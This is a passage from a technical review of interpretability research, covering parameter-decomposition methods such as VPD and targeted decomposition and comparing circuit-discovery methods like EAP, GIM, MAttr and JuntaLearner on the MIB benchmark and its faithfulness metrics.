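| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
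| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories came from the February replication. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract of the same study, reports the more favorable figures for new text, 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones.

Some rules were more specific than a description of the whole neuron. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, but its nine input weights have separate rules, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Another weight matters on the words "import" and "from".

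Still, 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model had no reliable rule, partly because the rules can't express meaning or anything that depends on distant text. A better language for rules might explain more weights. The choice of language model also changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the four models always ranked in the same order. Finally, a rule describes when removing a weight has an effect, which self-repair can hide, but not what the weight does in those cases.

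### Splitting dense weights into parts

Parameter decomposition writes the weights of an existing dense model as a sum of parts, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. Singular value decomposition also splits a matrix into parts, but the split does not depend on which parts the model uses together.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* with attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method looks for parts that add up to the original weights, keeping each part as simple as possible and using as few as possible for each input. It uses gradients to estimate which parts matter for an input, then trains those parts to reproduce the output by themselves. Each part covers the whole network and takes up as much memory as the original model, so the researchers worked only with toy networks, where the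 method could recover mechanisms they already knew.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, judged this method too expensive and too sensitive to its settings. Their version splits each weight matrix separately:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each part reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the parts can represent mechanisms in superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ is what the parts don't capture, and training keeps it small.

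A second network takes the model's activations as input and gives each part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each part by a random number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and the model's output should hardly change. A part with an importance of 1 therefore always stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can be scaled down by any amount, or removed, and the output should stay the same. A penalty on the importances pushes them towards zero.

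The random numbers help prevent parts that cancel each other out from being wrongly classified as unneeded. Suppose one part adds 10 to a logit and another subtracts 10. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts together could classify both as unneeded. Random ablation will eventually remove only one of them, which changes the logit by 10.

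The stochastic method handled harder toy networks than its predecessor, and other researchers applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small.

### Decomposing a whole language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) scaled the approach up to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In addition to random ablations, its method, VPD, uses gradients to search for the values of $m_c$ that damage the output most, then trains the parts to withstand them. Another new penalty discourages parts that are needed for many inputs, because otherwise one part could combine two unrelated mechanisms.

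The decomposition covers every matrix except the embedding and unembedding. It uses 9,972 parts, of which an average of 205 are needed at each token. The method used about the same number of parts even with up to eight times as much room for them, whereas transcoders kept filling the extra room by splitting their features into narrower ones.

The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the parts present, 2.84 when the unneeded parts were randomly ablated, and 2.94 when they were all removed. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after only about 12% of its training. This loss was still lower than transcoders reached with their usual training at the same sparsity, but the clear advantage disappeared when every method had the same training objective.

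The parts are also less independent than the objective requires. The KL divergence from the original output rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging ablation to 40.2 after 320 steps, so removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts still destroys the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete resistance to this search, because a strong enough search can add up tiny effects that never matter in practice, but they can't yet say how much resistance is enough.

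One advantage over transcoders is that the method also decomposes attention layers. A part of the query matrix and a part of the key matrix interact in head $h$ with strength

$$(u_Q^h)^{\top} R_\tau\, u_K^h$$

where $R_\tau$ is the rotation for two tokens $\tau$ positions apart. With 15 query parts and 48 key parts in the second layer, there are only 720 pairs to compare at each distance, instead of a table of all tokens. (The researchers also scale each pair and take its sign from data.) One pair was strong at short distances in several heads at once, and removing its query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. In this model, attending to the previous token is therefore a job for several heads together, although one of them does it most.

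The researchers also traced circuits on single prompts. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They refitted the importances to this one prediction, in two ways:

| How they chose the parts | Parts kept | Probability of "her" with only those parts | After the most damaging ablation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all the others together | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
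| Also withstand random and damaging ablations | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts are easy to interpret. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the next token, and two detect the verb "lost" and signal that a pronoun may follow. They also work when "lady" replaces "princess". But they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, because they leave out everything that favours other words.

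This is the same problem the February replication found, here in a dense model. Bushnaq and colleagues think it affects any method that finds a circuit by masking without such a search for damage, and therefore much of the circuit literature. Their own 150-part circuit is more trustworthy but much harder to read, and they explained only some of it.

In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call the approach more or less ready for use on models that people care about. No one has shown this, since the largest model fully decomposed so far has 67 million parameters.

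### Decomposing only what one task needs

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the computation needed by decomposing only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of texts. Everything else stays in the remainder $\Delta$, which is now large. On ordinary text, $\Delta$ is always fully present. On the chosen texts, training searches for the most damaging way to ablate $\Delta$, so the small parts have to reproduce the output without it.

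One decomposition of the same four-layer model focused on CSS, the language that controls the look of web pages. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 parts. A model made of only those parts stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but its divergence was 2 or more on every other language tested.

The researchers also studied a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters, using just two texts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Removing the parts specific to one completion erased it and hardly affected other text. The researchers then took two pairs of parts and swapped the directions they write, and the model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". This is good evidence for those parts, because the training objective does not require parts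 to keep working after a swap.

When the researchers left ordinary text out of the training, the parts still reproduced both completions, but removing those parts badly damaged the model's performance on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that the successful edit was fairly easy, because the model had memorised two short phrases.

### Two sparse matrices for one dense one

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also write a matrix as a sum of parts that each read one direction and write another. However, they look for directions with few non-zero entries instead of parts that few inputs need. If part $i$ reads $a_i$ and writes $b_i$, the objective is to minimise

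$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert Wx - \sum_i b_i\,(a_i^{\top} x)\Big\rVert^2$$

with a fixed limit on the total number of non-zero entries in all the $a_i$ and $b_i$. Stacking these vectors gives two sparse matrices whose product approximates $W$. The average is over activations from a small sample of text. A variant uses no text at all and just keeps the product close to $W$. It matches the weights more closely, but predicts worse when very few entries are left.

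Fitting the matrices involves no ablation and needs little data. A few thousand tokens were enough for one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, compared with about a million for transcoders. The largest model the researchers tried was Qwen3.5-27B, where they replaced only one matrix.

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small introduced errors that together raised the loss to 3.90. Retraining the non-zero entries lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from the start with the same number of non-zero weights, following Gao and colleagues, reached 3.45 but needed 140 times as many tokens.

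To find a circuit, Yan and colleagues rank the parts by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on a task, keep the top ones and replace the activations of the others with averages. When the replacements predicted text equally well, their circuits had fewer connections than those from transcoders or a modified version of VPD. Counting connections partly favours their method because its parts have to be sparse. In contrast, a part from a singular value decomposition of GPT-2 small's MLP output matrix can have 3,840 connections, because it reads 3,072 neurons and writes to 768 entries of the stream.

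A part with few connections may not be meaningful. Unlike the training of Gao and colleagues' models, GPT-2 small's training did not favour sparse weights, so there is less reason to expect a single entry of its residual stream to represent anything. Yan and colleagues also note that a different sample of text or a different starting point can produce different parts.

### Where ablation enters

All these methods work with weights, but every one of them uses ablation at some stage:

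| Method | Largest model | Ablation in making the parts | Ablation in finding what they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | None | Learned masks, with averages for the other nodes |
| Rules for single weights | Pythia-70M | None | Zeroing each weight |
| Attribution-based decomposition | Toy networks | Running only the parts with the largest attributions | The same test |
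| Stochastic decomposition | One layer of GPT-2 small | Random partial ablation | The same test |
| VPD | 67 million parameters | Random and deliberately damaging ablation | Masks refitted to one prompt |
| Targeted decomposition | 85 million parameters, without embeddings | The same, including the remainder | Removing parts one at a time |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | One matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model | None | Averages for all but the top-ranked parts |

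The results therefore depend on the text the researchers used and on what they substituted for a missing part. Searching for damaging ablations exposes parts that cancel each other, but it can't expose a backup. If either of two parts is enough to produce the right answer, training can mark one as needed and the other as unneeded, and no combination of ablations will reveal the mistake while the first stays in place. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that a decomposition may lose mechanisms this way, and that the risk may be greater in the targeted version, where the large remainder can absorb them.

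## How the methods compare on the same tasks

Most researchers choose their own models, prompts and scores when they test a method, so we can't compare figures between studies. Mueller and colleagues designed MIB to compare methods under the same conditions. Its circuit track covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt has a fixed corrupted version, and a private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the benchmark.

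### The faithfulness curve

Each method ranks the edges (or nodes) of the model. The benchmark builds circuits of nine sizes from the ranking, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges, and gives everything outside the circuit its activations from the corrupted prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference, the faithfulness of circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge patched. If the logit difference is 3.5 in the whole model, 0.5 with everything patched and 2.9 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 2.4/3, or 0.8.

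Plotting faithfulness against circuit size $k$ gives a curve, which the benchmark sums up in two ways:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk, \qquad \text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk$$

The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and exceeding the model's logit difference raises CMD as much as falling short by the same amount. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, with no upper limit.

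A random ranking of edges gives a sense of the scale, with a CMD of about 0.75 and a CPR of about 0.25. Random circuits recover almost none of the model's performance even with half the edges, and the benchmark interpolates linearly from there to the full model. The first half of the range therefore adds about 0.5 to the CMD, and the second half adds about 0.25.

The table gives CMD on IOI for three models. The last column gives AUROC for a small transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to implement a known IOI circuit. AUROC is the chance that a method scores a random edge from that circuit above a random edge outside it, so higher is better.

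| Method | GPT-2 small (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) | Llama 3.1 8B (CMD) | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
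| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | Not run | 0.74 |

The gradient methods did best overall. Exact patching was too slow for the larger models, and mask learning needed more memory than an 80-gigabyte GPU has. Exact patching also did badly on Qwen, although it measures what EAP only estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they could only run it on fewer examples, and because the effects of patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many together.

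Information flow routes, the only method in the table that doesn't use corrupted prompts, beat random circuits in most cases but did worse than random on IOI in Llama, where their CPR was only 0.09. A CPR below 0.25 means that some of the circuits had negative faithfulness, so they favoured the right answer less than the fully patched model did. On arithmetic in the same model, their CMD was a respectable 0.22. The method's scores are shares that add up to one at each node, so scores from different parts of the model aren't comparable. Mueller and colleagues therefore built its circuits by a greedy search from the output instead of taking the top edges.

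Neither DLA nor pure weight analysis was among the methods tested. DLA would be at a disadvantage because it can't detect heads that act only indirectly, such as the duplicate token heads. Separate studies have compared DLA with patching. Both methods pick out the name movers on IOI, but they often disagreed in McGrath and colleagues' Chinchilla model and in Nadaf's reward models.

### Corrected gradients

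Two newer methods keep the speed of attribution patching but change how gradients flow through the model. GIM, from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, makes three changes.

The first deals with self-repair inside an attention head, which hides the importance of positions that hold the same information. If $s_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$, and $g_j$ is how much the output would change with that weight, the gradient for the raw attention score is

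$$s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Suppose the raw scores are 5, 5 and 0, and the first two positions are useful ($g = 1$) while the third is useless ($g = 0$). The gradient for the first score is then 0.498 × 0.0034 = 0.0017, which makes the position look unimportant. GIM halves the raw scores before applying the softmax in the backward pass. This makes the attention weights more even, and the same formula then gives 0.019, about eleven times as much.

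The second change holds every normalisation scale fixed, as DLA does with the final one. In the third, GIM halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, to correct for double counting. For example, if $x$ falls from 3 to 0, $x^2$ falls by 9, but the gradient at 3 predicts a fall of 18.

Averaged over the benchmark's tasks and models, GIM's CPR was 2.13, against 1.56 for EAP-IG averaged over inputs and 0.93 for EAP, and GIM used about as much compute as EAP. On CMD, GIM and EAP-IG tied at 0.07. The GIM paper objects to CMD because it uses circuits that rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, so a method that correctly detects a strong negative edge will include it early, which lowers faithfulness. This objection is fair if the aim is to find what helps the right answer, but a circuit meant to reproduce the model should include negative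 edges.

RelP goes further towards direct attribution. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, apply it to single MLP neurons. It freezes the attention weights, normalisation scales and activation gates, then takes one gradient through the resulting linear model, halving it at products as GIM does. If $v(x)$ is a neuron's activation and $v(x')$ its activation on the corrupted prompt, its score is

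$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v(x)}$$

Unlike DLA, this includes effects that pass through later layers. It can also work without a corrupted prompt, by using zero in place of $v(x')$.

One comparison of RelP and integrated gradients used the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". In Llama 3.1 8B, RelP needed about 200 neurons for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Both results came from ablations in the original model, not the frozen one. Integrated gradients needed more neurons and ten backward passes instead of one.

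The choice of node mattered even more than the choice of gradient. With integrated gradients, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of single entries of the MLP layers' output. A neuron is a natural unit because it has its own non-linear step, while nothing similar singles out one entry of the output vector.

RelP's result is encouraging for a method that freezes attention, but subject-verb agreement may be an easy case. The two prompts in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so the heads may attend to the same positions in both. In tasks such as IOI, where the answer depends on redirecting attention, RelP attributes none of the effect to the redirection itself.

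Arora and colleagues report that RelP was the best attribution method on MIB. The GIM paper makes a similar claim for GIM, but its results don't include RelP, so we can't tell from them which method is better.

### The shared task and the current leaders

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe an open competition on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight ways of finding circuits:

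- One team combined existing methods. Its best entry averaged the scores from EAP, both kinds of EAP-IG and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores.
- Another kept EAP-IG but changed how to pick edges from its scores. The sign of an edge's score can vary between samples of the same task, so the team removed edges with inconsistent signs. It also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for positive edges and used an optimisation program to choose the final set.
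- The third scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

The combined method had a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 2.39 for exact edge patching and 1.89 for EAP-IG on the same private test set. The path method's CMD was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won because the best one depended on the metric. They did not compare how much compute the methods used, and most entries covered only some of the tasks.

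By September 2026, MAttr, the method from *Matryoshka attribution*, held first place on the benchmark's official leaderboard. It gives every component a trainable score. Each training step picks a random circuit size $k$, turns the scores into soft masks that sum to $k$, and moves each component towards its corrupted value by an amount that depends on its mask. Training then adjusts the scores to maximize the logit difference. Because the size varies from step to step, one run gives a ranking that works for circuits of all sizes.

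MAttr's average CPR was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the second-place method. CPR averages faithfulness over all circuit sizes, so a typical MAttr circuit favours the right answer several times as strongly as the model does. Such a circuit is useful for finding components that promote the answer, but it isn't a good copy of the model, which also contains components that work against the answer.

How JuntaLearner compares with MAttr depends on the metric. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) describes JuntaLearner, which is trained to find the sets of components that damage the answer most when their values are replaced with corrupted ones. Training starts with large sets, to catch effects that appear only when several components are missing, and gradually moves to smaller ones. On the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner did better by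 CMD, averaging about 0.24 to MAttr's 0.92 (lower is better), but MAttr did better by CPR. Random edge circuits have a CMD of about 0.7, but that comparison is only approximate because both methods' circuits consisted of nodes.

### What the scores reward

CMD and CPR both give equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, so half the weight falls on circuits with more than half the model's edges, which are too large to read. In GPT-2 small, a circuit with 0.2% of the edges has about 65, roughly the size of ACDC's circuit for the later-year task. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at 0.2% but matched the model perfectly from 0.5% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.0025, which rounds to zero. The differences between 0.01 and 0.03 in the table are therefore weak evidence of which method finds the best small circuits.

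*Matryoshka attribution* proposes a score that counts how often a circuit prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small sizes. MAttr's lead is less clear on this score, where integrated gradients sometimes do slightly better. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also give small circuits more weight and add two other tests. Removal measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit itself is patched. Specificity subtracts the average damage that the same patch does to other tasks. The table gives averages over 15 combinations of model and task, with single attention heads as nodes, ranked by signed score:

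| Method | Faithfulness | Removal | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Each method tends to do well on the test that resembles its own procedure. MAttr, which patches everything outside the circuit during training, does better on faithfulness than on removal, while JuntaLearner, which patches the circuit itself, does better on removal. EAP-IG scores below EAP here, although it usually scores above EAP in MIB. In one model, EAP-IG often ranked the same heads highest for different tasks, so removing them did widespread damage. Patching heads one at a time is the oldest method in the table, and it almost ties with JuntaLearner, even though the researchers chose JuntaLearner's settings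 using these same tasks.

The kind of ablation has a similar effect. MIB tests circuits by patching in activations from corrupted prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.03 (lower is better) when it used the same corrupted prompts to find the circuit, but 0.29 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because using corrupted prompts makes the search more like the test. In the model with a known circuit, average activations did better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.73 for corrupted prompts.

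Scoring methods against the known circuit changes other rankings too. Exact edge patching, which had the best CMD in GPT-2 small, gets 0.28, so it usually scores edges in the circuit below edges outside it. Information flow routes, far behind the gradient methods on CMD, tie with one version of EAP-IG at 0.71. This result is the best evidence that a faithfulness score can underrate a method that doesn't intervene, but it comes from only one task and one artificial six-layer model. Random scores should average 0.50 but got 0.44, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

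More fundamentally, faithfulness is an unfair test of DLA because a circuit that leaves out the name movers but keeps the backup name movers can still prefer the right name, since the backups take over. On IOI in GPT-2 small, patching the backups as a group lowered the logit difference by 0.74, while patching the name movers lowered it by only 0.14. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated this while holding varying sets of later heads at their original values, patching the name movers lowered it by 1.16 and patching the backups by 0.60. We would expect this second ranking from what the heads write in the intact model, but a test that lets later heads respond to the ablation would favour the first.

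The same study comes close to testing whether direct effects are a good guide for finding circuits. In some runs, JuntaLearner held fixed all the later heads outside the chosen set, which leaves mainly direct effects and those that pass through MLP layers. In GPT-2 small and Llama, this lowered all three scores slightly, but the estimated drops were small compared with their uncertainty. In Qwen3, it lowered faithfulness and removal more clearly but improved specificity, and the most specific circuits for all five tasks came from runs with at least some heads held fixed. Direct effects may therefore help separate a task's own heads from general-purpose ones in some models, but the circuit may reproduce or disable the behaviour less well.

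*Matryoshka attribution* found that its rankings of attention heads were similar to those from weaker gradient methods, and that the methods disagreed mostly about MLP layers. This is consistent with the difficulty that direct attribution and weight analysis have with MLP layers.

### Cost, prompts and thresholds

Accuracy on a benchmark is only one reason to choose a method. The table compares the practical requirements:

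| Method | Computation | Paired prompts | Inputs the result covers | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | One forward pass | Not needed, but usually a wrong token to compare | The prompt in the run | Only to decide which contributions count as large |
| Weight analysis | Matrix products, no forward pass | Not needed | Any input in principle, without showing which connections matter | Strong effect, since most large weights may be irrelevant |
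| Information flow routes | One forward pass | Not needed, but a second prompt helps isolate the task | The prompt in the run | Strong effect, since each step back applies the cut-off again |
| Exact patching | One forward pass per component or edge | Needed for patching, but not for zero or average ablation | The pairs tested | Circuit size |
| EAP and GIM | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Usually needed | The pairs tested | Circuit size |
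| RelP | One backward pass, plus forward passes | Optional | The prompts tested | Circuit size |
| MAttr and JuntaLearner | Many training steps | Needed in these tests | The pairs used in training, and similar ones | Circuit size, chosen after training |

How long exact patching takes depends on what we patch. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and patching them one at a time took 97 minutes on the slowest task that Vaidyanathan and colleagues timed. Training JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes. In GPT-2 small and Qwen3, which have 144 and 448 heads, training JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact patching, so there is little reason to use an approximation when studying heads in a small model. Models have many more edges than heads, and Mueller and colleagues left out exact edge patching wherever it would have taken more than a week.

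Paired prompts are often the harder requirement. They are easy to write for IOI, where changing one name is enough, but not for an unexpected answer in a long conversation. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues list sensitivity to "setup and contrastive inputs" as the main limitation of circuit discovery. DLA, information flow routes, and RelP with a zero baseline can start from just the prompt we want to explain. Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits remained competitive when chosen without pairs, although the researchers still used the right and wrong verbs to measure success.

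The benchmark tests many circuit sizes to avoid choosing a threshold, but a researcher describing a circuit has to choose a threshold. Taking the edges with the highest scores can leave a circuit with no complete path from input to output. Growing the circuit backward from the output guarantees that every edge connects to the output, but can exclude a high-scoring edge that reaches the output only through a low-scoring one. Two researchers with the same scores can therefore report different circuits.
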